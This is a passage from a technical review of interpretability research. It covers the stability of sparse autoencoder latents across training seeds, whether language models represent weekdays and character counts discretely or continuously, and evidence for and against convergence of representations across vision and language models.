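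Lim and colleagues then tested whether the matches were accidental by comparing when the latents fired. The activations of a stable latent and its best match in another SAE had a median correlation of 0.90, compared with at most 0.03 for the second-best match. If stable latents were arbitrary tiles on a curve, each would often overlap with two tiles in the other SAE, so this is good evidence that most of them are not. The evidence doesn't apply to unstable latents. Lim and colleagues suggest that crowded regions hold important concepts that many latents represent in every run, but they didn't test this.

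The value of k mattered far more in these SAEs than in those trained on GPT-2. The share of stable latents was 64% at k = 64, 56% at k = 128, and 3.4% at k = 256. Most latents at k = 256 never fired, but even among those that did, only about 16% were stable.

Latents that fire together can still affect the network differently. In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Li (2026) tested this in the vision models DINOv2 and SigLIP. Li removed a latent's contribution from one layer and recorded how the model's output changed, then did the same with the latent's match from another seed. A pair passed if the squared difference between the two changes was at most a quarter of the squared size of the first. Depending on the model, the layer and the size of the SAE, 12% to 70% of pairs passed. None passed after Li shuffled the matches.

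A similar test at the edited layer shows why similar directions are not enough. The error there is

1 + r² − 2rcρ

where c is the cosine between the decoder directions, ρ measures how well the latents' activations agree across inputs, and r is the ratio of their overall strengths. With c = 0.95, ρ = 0.9 and r = 1, the error is 0.29 and the pair fails, even though its cosine is far above 0.7. When Li fitted thresholds to predict which pairs would pass the output test, the one for the decoder cosine came out at 0.96. Studies that use 0.7 may therefore count many latents as shared that one couldn't exchange for each other, at least in vision models.

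### Whether better training restores agreement

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that SAEs can find consistent features. They trained several kinds of SAE on Pythia-160M with three seeds each and chose the settings that gave the most agreement between seeds. TopK SAEs reached an agreement score of about 0.80.

This score is the average cosine between matched decoder directions, not a share of latents, and it places no condition on the encoder, so it contradicts the 42% less directly than it seems to. Agreement was still widespread. In one comparison, 83% of pairs had a cosine above 0.58, and a language model rated the explanations within these pairs as much more alike than those within the other pairs. The rarest latents had an average cosine of 0.51 with their partners, while the most frequent averaged 0.96.

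Song and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to hope that two training runs can find the same features. Suppose that every activation is an exact sum of at most k dictionary entries, and that no two different such sums give the same activation. Then, with suitable data, only one dictionary fits, apart from the order and scaling of its entries.

Real SAEs are far from meeting these conditions. The theorem guarantees uniqueness given k · C(m, k)² suitable examples, where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k of m latents. For 16 latents and k = 3, that is 940,800 examples. For the GPT-2 SAEs, with 16,384 latents and k = 64, the number has more than 360 digits. Far fewer examples may be enough in practice, but the theorem doesn't show this. The theorem also assumes exact reconstruction, while the GPT-2 SAEs left about 11% of the variation in the activations unexplained.

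Training on more data makes SAEs share more latents, up to a point. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on small amounts of data with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. For one type of SAE on Gemma-2-2B, the share of latents that passed Paulo and Belrose's test rose from 2% with 5 million tokens to 29% with 50 million. Reconstruction was already close to the reference SAE's at 5 million tokens, so we can't use reconstruction to judge whether two SAEs have the same latents.

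This experiment did not test the effect of changing the seed. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues print, the matched latents even have the same position in both dictionaries, which suggests that the SAEs started from the same weights. The GPT-2 experiment did vary the seed, and the unstable share fell as training grew from 10 million to 10 billion tokens but levelled off at about 8%.

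Another proposed remedy is the archetypal SAE, which builds each decoder direction from a fixed set of reference points in the data. *Ablating Archetypes* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) found that its apparent consistency came from giving every run the same initial dictionary. On a vision model, the average distance (one minus the cosine) between matched latents was 0.43 for ordinary SAEs with random starts, 0.24 for archetypal SAEs, and 0.07 for ordinary SAEs that started from the same reference points. On Pythia-160M, archetypal SAEs with random starts had dictionaries that moved towards each other more slowly than those of ordinary SAEs.

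Agreement between runs is evidence about the network only if the runs could have learned different features. Agreement among the SAEs in Gemma Scope, a widely used collection from Google DeepMind, should therefore be treated with caution, because all of them started from the same seed.

The choice of activation function is disputed. Song and colleagues found TopK more consistent than ReLU SAEs, while Paulo and Belrose found the opposite. Differences in how many latents never fire may explain part of the conflict. The GPT-2 results favour ReLU on consistency, but at a price:

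| SAE on layer 7 of GPT-2 | Latents active per token | Variation explained | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| ReLU | 91 | 85.6% | 0.6% | 76.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |

Poorer reconstruction can't be the only reason the ReLU SAEs agree more. The SAEs in the second and third rows explain nearly the same share of the variation, but the TopK SAE has about nine times as many unstable latents.

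Gerasimov and colleagues largely avoided this drawback by pooling latents from many SAEs, removing near-duplicates and building a new dictionary from those that reappeared most often. After brief further training, the dictionary reconstructed activations about as well as an ordinary SAE and had far fewer unstable latents. But the further training made some of the chosen latents less likely to reappear, which suggests that unstable directions help somewhat with reconstruction.

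### An unstable tool or an undetermined list

SAEs trained on the same model with different seeds could learn different features in either of two cases. The network may have a definite list of features and the SAEs miss some of them, which is a flaw in the method. Or the activations may fill a plane evenly, so that no pair of axes is more correct than any other and even a perfect method couldn't identify a correct pair.

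Disagreement between seeds does not prove that the network lacks a definite list of features, because experiments on artificial data show that the SAE alone can cause it. The 20 features that Gerasimov and colleagues placed in one plane were definite, and the researchers partly recovered them by analysing the SAE's errors. Song and colleagues trained SAEs with 160 latents on data made from 80 known features. The average cosine was 0.95 between the known features and their matches in an SAE, but 0.77 between two SAEs. With twice as many latents as features, several latents can match one feature well, and different runs end up with different sets of latents.

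Nobody knows the true list of features for a language model, so the same check isn't possible there. The next best test is whether the disagreement disappears as SAEs improve. Much of it does, since ReLU SAEs trained on the same layer of GPT-2 had almost no unstable latents. The 8% that remained after 10 billion tokens therefore can't measure how much is undetermined in GPT-2 itself. But the ReLU SAEs also explained less of the variation, and there could be no single correct list of features for the part they left out.

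Agreement between seeds can mislead as well. All SAEs learn to activate few latents at a time, so they can all make the same mistake. In the network with three colours and three shapes, two large SAEs could both learn the nine coloured shapes from different random starts. Every latent would have a perfect match in the other SAE, but neither dictionary would contain any of the network's six features.

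## Days of the week and line lengths: separate points or continuous curves

We can't tell from SAE latents whether a feature is continuous, so we have to look at the activations themselves and at what happens when they change. In language models, the day of the week and the number of characters so far in a line of text both lie on curves, but the days behave much more like seven separate points, while the character counts fill their curve.

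### The weekday circle

Engels and colleagues found the weekday circle by grouping SAE latents with similar decoder directions. They rebuilt GPT-2's activations from one group at a time and plotted the results along their main directions of variation. In one group, the points for the seven days lay around a circle in calendar order. Other groups formed circles for the months and the years of the twentieth century. Days and months also formed circles in Mistral 7B.

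They used two scores to test whether a feature met their definition of irreducible. The first measures how much one coordinate depends on the other, after rotating the axes to make that dependence as small as possible. It is zero for two independent features. The second is the largest share of points that fits in a narrow, straight band. For two features that never occur together, such a band might contain half of the points, but if the seven days of the week lie on a circle, it can pass through at most two of them, or 29%. Out of 1,000 groups in GPT-2, the ones for days, months and years ranked 9th, 28th and 15th as candidates for irreducible features.

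Neither score tests whether a feature is continuous, since seven separate points can do very well on both.

Engels and colleagues also tested whether models use the circle. They asked questions such as which day is two days from Monday. Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 correctly and Llama 3 8B answered 29. On 144 similar questions about months, Mistral got 125 right and Llama got 143. GPT-2 got 8 of the day questions and 10 of the month questions right, so a model can have these circles without being able to do the arithmetic.

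In the two larger models, the researchers moved the activation for the day in the question to another day's position on the circle and replaced the rest of the activation, outside the circle's plane, with its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation with one from a question about the other day. When they also tried positions inside and outside the circle in Mistral, the answer depended mainly on the angle.

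### How word counts produce a circle

The circle may come from how often months appear near each other in text. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) noticed in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* that this depends mainly on how far apart the months are in the year, so January and March appear together about as often as June and August. The researchers proved that this pattern is enough to produce a circle in word embeddings, which methods such as word2vec learn entirely from how often words occur together.

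Suppose we score each pair of seasons by how much more often they occur together than chance would predict:

| | Spring | Summer | Autumn | Winter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring | 1.0 | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0.3 |
| Summer | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.3 | −0.2 |
| Autumn | −0.2 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| Winter | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0.3 | 1.0 |

The embedding method looks for vectors whose products reproduce this table. Apart from a coordinate that is the same for all four words, a solution is:

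| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring | 0.77 | 0 | 0.22 |
| Summer | 0 | 0.77 | −0.22 |
| Autumn | −0.77 | 0 | 0.22 |
| Winter | 0 | −0.77 | −0.22 |

The first two coordinates place the seasons around a circle in order. The third makes the circle ripple up and down. With more words, the coordinates are sines and cosines of the position in the cycle, much like the waves that Saxe and colleagues predicted for items arranged in a ring. If the strength of the association falls exponentially with distance, the size of the n-th wave is proportional to

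√(2σ / (1 + σ²π²n²))

where σ sets how far the association reaches and the whole cycle has length 2. With σ = 0.5, the second wave is a little over half as large as the first. For a sequence that doesn't return to its start, such as the years of a century, a similar calculation gives an open curve with ripples. Karkada and colleagues found a close match between these predictions and both word embeddings trained on Wikipedia and the internal activations of a large language model.

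The circle survived even when they removed every sentence that mentioned two months, provided the embeddings had a moderate number of dimensions. They attribute this to the many other words that also depend on the time of year. If "snow" appears near both December and January, it connects the two months even if they never appear in the same sentence.

*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) reached a similar conclusion by studying superposition. The features in the toy network of Elhage and colleagues were unrelated, so overlap between the features' directions only caused errors. Prieto and colleagues instead trained networks to compress lists of words that occur together in internet text. Related words formed clusters and cycles, especially in networks trained with weight decay.

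This account helps explain why the circle recurs in different models, since they learn from text with similar statistics. It doesn't imply that the models share directions, because the sine and cosine waves are equally strong, so any rotation within the plane works equally well, as with the bird–fish and flower–tree distinctions of Nava and Wyart.

The example also shows why a circle is weak evidence of continuity. The solution for the table of seasons lies on a circle, even though the table contains only four words and nothing between spring and summer.

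### What a continuous feature requires

Whether the space between two days means anything depends on which values the feature can take. Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, define a feature as a set of possible values with a distance between each pair. They assume that each value has its own direction in activation space and that the direction changes continuously with the value. The directions therefore have the same basic shape as the values. A circle of hues gives a loop, a range of years gives a curve, and a set of seven values gives seven points.

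For "day of the week", the theory therefore predicts seven points if the feature is the name of the day, and a loop if it is the position within the week, because Tuesday evening then has its own place.

Modell and colleagues also assume that the cosine similarity between two nearby values depends on their distance and falls as it grows. They prove that lengths along the curve are then proportional to distances between values. In GPT-2, the years of the twentieth century lay along a curve in almost perfect order, but the lengths didn't match the number of years between them. They matched much better (a correlation of 0.99) on the scale log(2019 − year), where 2019 is the year GPT-2 was released. On this scale, the step from 1989 to 1999 is 4.6 times as long as the step from 1900 to 1910. The researchers chose this scale after the simpler one failed, so the good fit is weaker evidence than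 a successful prediction would be. For the dates of the year in an OpenAI embedding model, the ordinary circular distance already gave a correlation of 0.97.

Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, Not a Ring*, set two requirements for calling such a curve continuous. Ordinary inputs must produce activations between the known points, and those activations must affect the model's behaviour in a way that fits intermediate values. The curve for the car's position in Goodfire's model of the valley meets both requirements.

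Engels and colleagues found the first evidence of points between weekdays. They noted that their weekday points had nothing between them, then gave Mistral 7B phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday". In layer 30, the early version lay slightly towards Sunday and the late version slightly towards Tuesday, as expected if the angle represented time. This agrees with Anthropic's suggestion that midnight on Tuesday should lie between Tuesday and Wednesday.

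### Smooth changes near the output

In May 2026, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues reported evidence for intermediate effects in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*. They asked Llama 3.1 8B which day came a given number of days after another. At layer 28, they averaged the activations for all questions with the same answer and fitted a smooth closed curve through the seven averages. They then replaced the model's activation with points along the curve and recorded the probabilities of its answers.

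Moving from Monday to Thursday along the curve shifted the probability steadily from Monday to Tuesday, then to Wednesday and Thursday. Moving in a straight line made it jump between days that aren't neighbours. The output probabilities differed from those the model normally produces by a total of 0.34 along the curve and 0.93 along the straight line. Months, letters of the alphabet and people's ages gave similar results.

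They also worked backwards, choosing a path through the model's normal output probabilities and searching for activations that would produce it. The path these activations traced was closer to the fitted curve than to a straight line. The activations and the outputs therefore have related shapes, at least in this layer.

However, a smooth change in the probabilities doesn't show that the model represents anything between two days. The model has only a few layers left after layer 28, so an activation halfway between Tuesday and Wednesday may just raise the scores of both words. Mixing two separate states can therefore produce an output of 50% Tuesday and 50% Wednesday.

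### Plateaus and boundaries

If the days are separate states, a small movement away from one of them should have little effect until it crosses a boundary. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, found that many activations behave this way. They took two texts that differed only in the last word, such as "The house at the end of the street was very" and "The house at the end of the street was in". After the first layer, they replaced the last word's activation with points on the line between the activations from the two texts, and measured how much the final layer's output changed.

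The final layer changed little at first, then jumped, then changed little again. Researchers call the flat parts activation plateaus. When the two texts were similar, such as ones ending in "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the change was steadier, which Janiak and colleagues took as a sign that both lay in the same region. The final layer also changed steadily in models with random weights. The jumps became sharper as training went on and as models grew, though Gemma was an exception.

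These plateaus resemble the stronger version of Shea's account, in which all the points in a cluster count as the same. But a jump along a straight line doesn't rule out a continuous feature, because the line may leave a curved path that the model handles smoothly. To tell, researchers have to look for plateaus along the curve itself.

Gupta and colleagues did this in Llama 3.1 8B. They used 20 sentence templates with each of the seven days, such as "On Monday, she missed her train." At layer 2, they averaged the activations for each day and fitted a smooth closed curve through the averages, which they call a ring. To move a sentence's activation a to position u on the ring, they computed

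a + σ(u) − c

where σ(u) is the point on the ring and c is the average for the day in the sentence. The sentence thus keeps whatever else its activation represents. Then they recorded the effect at layer 28, at the end of the sentence.

When the researchers moved around the ring in equal steps, the later activations and the model's predictions changed slowly near each day and quickly between days. To confirm this, they measured how much tiny changes at layer 2 affected layer 28, both on the ring and at points inside and outside it. Sensitivity had seven minima, one at each day. The regions of low sensitivity stretched inwards and outwards like the spokes of a wheel, which gave the paper its title.

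The size of the effect depends on the model and on the direction of the change. The numbers below compare sensitivity between the days with sensitivity at the days, so 1 would mean no difference:

| Model | Changes along the ring | All directions combined |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.71 | 1.12 |
| Mistral 7B | 6.68 | 1.30 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.34 | 1.01 |

Movement along the ring gives strong evidence for seven states in the two newer models but much weaker evidence in GPT-2 XL. This evidence also relies on the assumption that natural activations lie where sensitivity is low. Earlier experiments support the assumption, but Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the cause of plateaus is not yet clear.

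### Why early and late layers disagree

Gupta and colleagues also repeated the arithmetic questions of Wurgaft and colleagues. Moving the activation for the day in the question at layer 2 changed the output in steps, while moving the activation at the answer position at layer 28 changed it smoothly. The number of layers after the change could explain the difference. Suppose that each layer pulls an activation slightly towards the nearer of two days, so that a fraction x of the way from Tuesday to Wednesday becomes 3x² − 2x³:

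| Starting position | After one layer | After three layers | After six layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

In this example, six layers together turn a smooth path into a step, even though no single layer has a sharp boundary. Real layers are more complicated, but in Llama the contrast between the days and the gaps between them grew from layer to layer.

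The two experiments also changed activations at different positions. Moving the activation at the day in the question produced the right new answer about 70% of the time up to layer 14, but never by layer 22. Moving the activation at the answer position never worked before layer 18, but succeeded 83% of the time at layer 31. The late curve therefore represents the answer the model is about to give, and its smoothness is better evidence about the output probabilities than about how the model represents the day it has read.

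The weekday words in the model's output strengthen the seven steps but don't explain all of them. These words could produce steps because the vocabulary has a word for Tuesday and a word for Wednesday but none for the space between, and their scores change a lot as one moves around the ring. To test this, Gupta and colleagues removed the 14 weekday tokens (each day with and without a space before it) from the output. The overall changes became much smaller, but the seven peaks between the days remained. The pattern also appeared in random sets of other tokens. It was strongest in tokens unrelated to weekdays, whose output directions were no closer to those of the weekdays than random tokens' were.

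### Looking for inputs between the days

Low sensitivity near the days would matter less if ordinary text often produced activations in the gaps between them. Gupta and colleagues looked for such text in three ways, first by varying the time of day. They gave Llama sentences of the form "It was {time} on {day}." and compared the activations at the word for the day. The main direction of variation tracked the hour and was almost perpendicular to the plane of the weekday ring. 99.8% of the differences between hours lay outside that plane.

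The remaining part shifted in the direction Engels and colleagues had reported, with early hours closer to the previous day and late hours closer to the next. But the shifts were at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. If the angle represented time, an activation for just before midnight should be about halfway to the next day, more than 20 degrees away. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size.

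They then tested whether the model uses the angle to represent the time of day. For texts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", they calculated the model's average predicted hour. Moving the weekday activation halfway to a neighbouring day changed this by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. They also moved the activation by the same distance along the off-ring part of the difference between "late" and "early". This made the predicted hour 1.1 hours later in one direction and 1.8 hours earlier in the other. The model represents the time of day, but in a direction off the ring.

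A point between two days might instead represent uncertainty about which day is meant. The researchers wrote 6,720 sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves." and varied how strongly each favoured one of the days. As the two days became equally likely, the activation at the end of the sentence moved towards the centre of the ring but stayed close to one day's spoke. When the sentence favoured the second day instead, the activation was usually on that day's spoke.

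Averaging the activations would have hidden this result. If half of them lie on Monday's spoke and half on Wednesday's, their average lies between the two, where there may be no activations. Gupta and colleagues avoided this by separating the two groups. But the spokes for neighbouring days were too close together to separate the groups cleanly, so the test is least informative about the gaps between those days, which matter most.

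In 32,799 excerpts from web pages, each ending in a day of the week, the activations for any one day were so scattered that they seemed to fill the gaps between days. The typical scatter was 0.65 times the radius of the ring, and neighbouring days were only 0.90 radii apart. To find out why, the researchers replaced the last word of each excerpt with each of the seven days in turn, then subtracted the average of the seven activations from each one. The scatter fell to 0.23 radii, and seven clear clusters appeared.

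This subtraction removes any shift that affects all seven days equally. It would not remove a rotation, because a rotation moves days on opposite sides of the ring in opposite directions and leaves their average almost unchanged. The clusters stayed aligned with the days, so the surrounding text had mainly shifted the whole ring rather than rotated it. An activation can therefore lie between Monday and Tuesday in the overall plot without representing a time between them.

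These results favour the interpretation that the feature is the name of the day. They don't show that other curves are equally discrete, and Gupta and colleagues point out that weekdays are especially likely to be discrete because there are only seven. They leave the same tests on continuous features, such as colour, to future work.

### Counting characters in a line

The number of characters in a line can take many more values than the day of the week. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines in text with a fixed width, as in old emails and computer code. The model receives tokens rather than letters, and its input doesn't include the width. It has to infer the limit from earlier lines, count the characters in the current line, and determine whether the next word will fit. In one example, the limit is 50 characters,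 the line already has 42, and the next word is "aluminum." The word needs ten characters, including the space before it and the full stop, but only eight remain, so the model starts a new line.

The researchers averaged the activations after the second layer for each count from 1 to 150. The averages formed a twisting curve, and six dimensions captured 95% of their variation. A method related to the SAE divided the curve among ten latents. For example, one was active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65. Two latents were active at most counts, and their relative strengths showed where the count lay between them, much as an exact angle can be inferred from the relative strengths of two curve detectors in an image classifier.

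If the 150 counts were evenly spaced along a straight line from zero, the longest activation would have to be 150 times as long as the shortest, and the model's rescaling of activations would remove most of the differences in length. Giving each count its own perpendicular direction would solve this problem but take up 150 dimensions. A curve that bends through only six dimensions still keeps nearby counts distinguishable. Gurnee and colleagues showed that squeezing many ordered points into few dimensions naturally produces ripples, which fits the waves that Karkada and colleagues derived.

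The curve also makes it easy to compare the count with the limit. The model represents the width of the line on a second curve, and an attention head, a component that reads information from earlier tokens, rotates one curve relative to the other. Suppose that each character turns both representations by 2 degrees around a circle, and the head turns the count by another 16 degrees. For a count c and a width w, the match between them is

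cos(2° × (w − c − 8))

The head's attention score is highest when eight characters remain, whether the line width is 50 or 80. If the model represented the character count and the line width along straight lines, the head could only multiply the two numbers, and the score would keep growing as the count rose instead of peaking near the end of the line of text.

A single circle gives a broad peak, since a line with 20 characters remaining still scores 0.91. Averaging in a second circle that turns five times as fast lowers that score to 0.21 and keeps the peak at 1. A ripple in the curve narrows the peak just as the second circle does, and networks that learn modular addition combine several frequencies for the same reason.

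Even so, a single head isn't precise enough. The researchers found one whose output was about the same for 5 and 17 remaining characters, but other heads used different rotations, and the sum of the heads' outputs distinguished all the values in the relevant range. Near the end of the network, the number of remaining characters and the length of the next word lie in almost perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary separates the words that fit from those that don't.

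To check that the model uses this curve, Gurnee and colleagues removed its six dimensions from an early layer. Predictions got much worse where the correct next token was a line break and changed little elsewhere. In the "aluminum" example, they replaced the average activation for 42 characters with the average for other counts, which changed whether the model broke the line, even when they changed only the six dimensions.

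Unlike the weekday ring, the line-length curve therefore has intermediate values that the model uses. Counts such as 43 and 44 occur in ordinary text, their activations lie in order along the curve, and the distance to the line-length limit affects what the model does next. The counts are whole numbers, so strictly there are 150 points. But classifiers trained to read the count from the activations were typically off by about five characters. Activations for neighbouring counts overlap, with no gap between 42 and 43.

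### Beliefs that vary continuously

The average and spread of a set of numbers can vary continuously. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.2 long lists of numbers drawn at random from a bell curve. After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next one closely matched the true curve. The researchers call this the model's belief about the source of the numbers.

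When Sarfati and colleagues varied the mean from 300 to 700 and kept the spread the same, the activations traced a smooth, bent path. They also trained classifiers to recognise particular means. They could estimate the direction that detected a mean of 350 from those for 300 and 400, without training on any lists with a mean of 350. They contrast this with classifiers for cats, dogs and horses, where one wouldn't expect such an order.

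They then tried to change the model's belief from a mean of 300 to a mean of 500. Moving in a straight line towards the activations for 700 produced the right mean, but the predictions were far too spread out. Moving along the curve kept the standard deviation much closer to its original value of 100. An even mixture of the bell curves for 300 and 700 would also have a mean of 500, but a standard deviation of about 224. A correct mean therefore doesn't show that the model is in an intermediate state, just as an even split between Tuesday and Wednesday doesn't show that it represents Tuesday night.

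The researchers also changed the source partway through a list, from a mean of 300 to a mean of 700. The model's predicted mean adjusted quickly, but the predicted spread grew and took about 300 tokens to return to normal, so the model did not follow the curve for a constant spread from the old mean to the new one. Even when every point on a fitted curve corresponds to a real value, a network can move between two of those values without following the curve.

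## Similarity structure across many models: the Platonic Representation Hypothesis

The weekday ring and the line-length curve each take up only a few directions in one model, but the broadest claims that networks learn the same representations are about whole layers. To test these claims, researchers check whether inputs that one network represents similarly are also represented similarly by the other, regardless of what any single direction represents. Laakso and Cottrell did this by comparing distances between colour samples. Recent studies do it for hundreds of pairs of large models, including pairs with one model trained only on images and the other only on text.

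### Two measures of similarity

Researchers compare a vision model with a language model by giving the vision model photographs and the language model their captions. They treat each photograph and its caption as one item.

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares all the similarities between items. First, one subtracts each network's average activation from all its activations. Let Kᵢⱼ be the similarity of items i and j in one network, which one gets by multiplying their centred activations entry by entry and adding the products. Let Lᵢⱼ be the same for the other network. Then

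CKA = Σᵢⱼ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σᵢⱼ Kᵢⱼ² · Σᵢⱼ Lᵢⱼ²)

The result is 1 if the two tables of similarities are the same up to an overall scale. Rotating the activations doesn't change it.

Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap uses only the closest items. If A(i) and B(i) are the sets of the k items closest to item i in the two networks, the overlap is the average over all items of

|A(i) ∩ B(i)| / k

where the top line counts the items in both sets. For example, suppose each network represents five objects by a single number:

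| Object | Vision model | Language model | Nearest in vision model | Nearest in language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0 | 5 | Dog | Dog |
| Dog | 1 | 6 | Cat | Cat |
| Car | 5 | 0 | Bus | Bus |
| Bus | 6 | 1 | Car | Car |
| Oak | 10 | 10 | Bus | Dog |

With k = 1, four of the five nearest neighbours match, so the overlap is 0.8. When each activation is a single number, CKA is the square of the correlation between the two columns, which is 0.05 here. Shuffling the objects in one network would give an average of 0.25 on either measure. The two models share far more neighbours than they would by chance, but CKA shows no agreement because the animals and vehicles have swapped places.

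### The hypothesis and its evidence

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed that networks trained on different data, even different kinds of data such as images and text, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real objects; the images and text correspond to the shadows.

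Huh and colleagues first compared 78 vision models on 1,000 photographs of places, measuring how many of each photograph's ten nearest neighbours two models shared. The more of 19 other image tasks the models did well on, the more similar their representations were to one another's.

They then compared language models from the BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA families with vision models on 1,024 images and captions from Wikipedia. For each pair of models, they reported the score of the best-matching layers. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbours overlapped with those in the vision models. Better vision models also overlapped more with the language models.

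However, the overlap reached only 0.16, so on average fewer than two of an item's ten nearest neighbours were the same in both models. Chance would give 0.01. Huh and colleagues left open whether the gap between 0.16 and 1 is noise or a real difference. With CKA, they found only a very weak trend, even among models of the same kind. They preferred to compare nearest neighbours because the exact similarity of unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates, may not matter.

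### Reasons to expect convergence

Huh and colleagues offered three reasons why networks would converge. The first is that fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so training a network on more tasks leaves fewer representations it could learn. The second is that if there is a best representation, larger networks are more likely to be able to reach it. The third is that networks tend to find simple solutions. They think this tendency grows with network size, which would keep large networks from using their extra capacity on complicated solutions that differ from one network to another.

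Networks trained on the same task can still learn different solutions, as when networks that learned modular addition used different frequencies. The first argument applies only to networks that have to perform many different tasks.

Huh and colleagues also described an idealised world in which they could derive convergence mathematically. The world is a sequence of events, and each event has exactly one image and one description. A network learns to tell pairs of observations that occur close together in time from random pairs. The best possible network then makes the similarity of observations a and b equal, apart from a constant, to

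log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))]

If two events occur together three times as often as expected by chance, this quantity is log 3 ≈ 1.1. The probabilities are the same whether one observes the events as images or as text, so both networks learn the same pairwise similarities. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) contains a related theorem for a family of networks that learn by prediction. Under the theorem, if images and texts depict the same world and the training pairs relate the same states of it, the solutions are the same up to a rotation.

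Real images and texts don't correspond one to one. A photograph can have many captions, and no photograph conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech". Huh and colleagues suggested that the information two inputs share limits how similar their representations can become. In their tests, image and text representations were more similar when the captions were more detailed.

### Correcting for chance

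The rise in similarity with capability could also come from how researchers measure similarity. More capable models tend to be wider and deeper, and both properties raise some similarity scores even for unrelated networks.

Width matters for CKA because unrelated activations are nearly perpendicular in a space with far more dimensions than there are items. Each item then resembles only itself, so the tables of similarities between items from two such spaces look alike, with large values on the diagonal and small ones elsewhere.

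To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues used their shuffled baseline, with the best pair of layers chosen anew in each shuffle. They took as a threshold t the score that only 5% of shuffles exceed, and converted the real score s to

max((s − t)/(1 − t), 0)

A CKA of 0.50 with a threshold of 0.40 becomes 0.17, for example, and a perfect score stays at 1.

They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models and computed the correlation between each measure and the language models' capability. Calibration lowered the correlation from 0.86 to 0.45 for CKA and from 0.89 to 0.39 for Procrustes distance, which measures how closely two sets of activations match after the best rotation. The correlation for nearest-neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85.

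Gröger and colleagues also tested a version of CKA that depends mainly on the distances between nearby items, and it showed no similarity after calibration. They therefore proposed the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, that networks converge on which items are neighbours but not on the distances between them. This is a weaker claim than the Platonic one, since networks with the same distances must also have the same neighbours.

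### Whether only neighbourhoods converge

Unlike CKA, nearest-neighbour overlap covers only nearby items and ignores exact distances. In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis? Structure over Geometry*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) separated these two differences by adding a measure that covers all items but ignores exact distances.

They used the minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects all the items with the smallest total length. A tree with n items has n − 1 links. The score is the share of these links that appear in both networks' trees. In the example with five objects, the vision model's tree links cat–dog, dog–car, car–bus and bus–oak. The language model's tree links car–bus, bus–cat, cat–dog and dog–oak. Two of the four links match, so the score is 0.5.

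On the same 204 pairs of models, the calibrated tree score was always above chance and generally rose with model size. You et al. then gave a shared link less weight the more its length differed between the two networks. With a moderate penalty, which reduces a link's weight to about 0.39 when the lengths differ by 10%, the average tree score fell to 35% of its original value. With a penalty ten times stricter, it fell to 5.5%. The neighbour score fell almost as much. A stricter penalty necessarily lowers the scores, but it also weakened their rise with model size. You et al. concluded that networks converge on relations between items at both small and large scales, and much less on distances.

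In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (October 2026) dispute part of this. They point out that a minimum spanning tree always links each item to its nearest neighbour. Both shared links in the five-object example, cat–dog and car–bus, are nearest-neighbour links. In real pairs of vision and language models, about 88% of the shared links were of this kind. The tree score therefore mostly repeats the neighbour score, which explains why You and colleagues found a correlation of 0.968 between them. In nearly all pairs, there were more of the other shared links than expected by chance, but their number had no established trend with model size.

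### How calibration can remove a trend

Shi and colleagues also question whether the loss of the CKA trend is real. They give the exact average CKA after shuffling n items:

√(P_A P_B) / (n − 1)

P_A and P_B are the effective numbers of dimensions over which the two networks' activations vary. With 1,024 items, the average is 0.10 if both networks have 100 effective dimensions and 0.39 if both have 400. The average therefore differs from layer to layer, whereas the chance level for neighbour overlap is the same for every layer.

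This causes a problem when one calibrates the best score over all pairs of layers, because the best score in a shuffle tends to come from the layers with the highest chance level, which may not be the layers with the best real match. Suppose the CKA of 0.50 came from two layers whose own threshold is 0.10, and the threshold of 0.40 came from two other layers. Calibrating the best-matching layers by themselves would give 0.44 instead of 0.17. If a family's larger models have layers with higher chance levels, the calibrated score can fall with size even though the best match improves.

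Shi and colleagues tested this in four families of language models. The table shows how closely the rank order of CKA with vision models followed the rank order of size:

| Family | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
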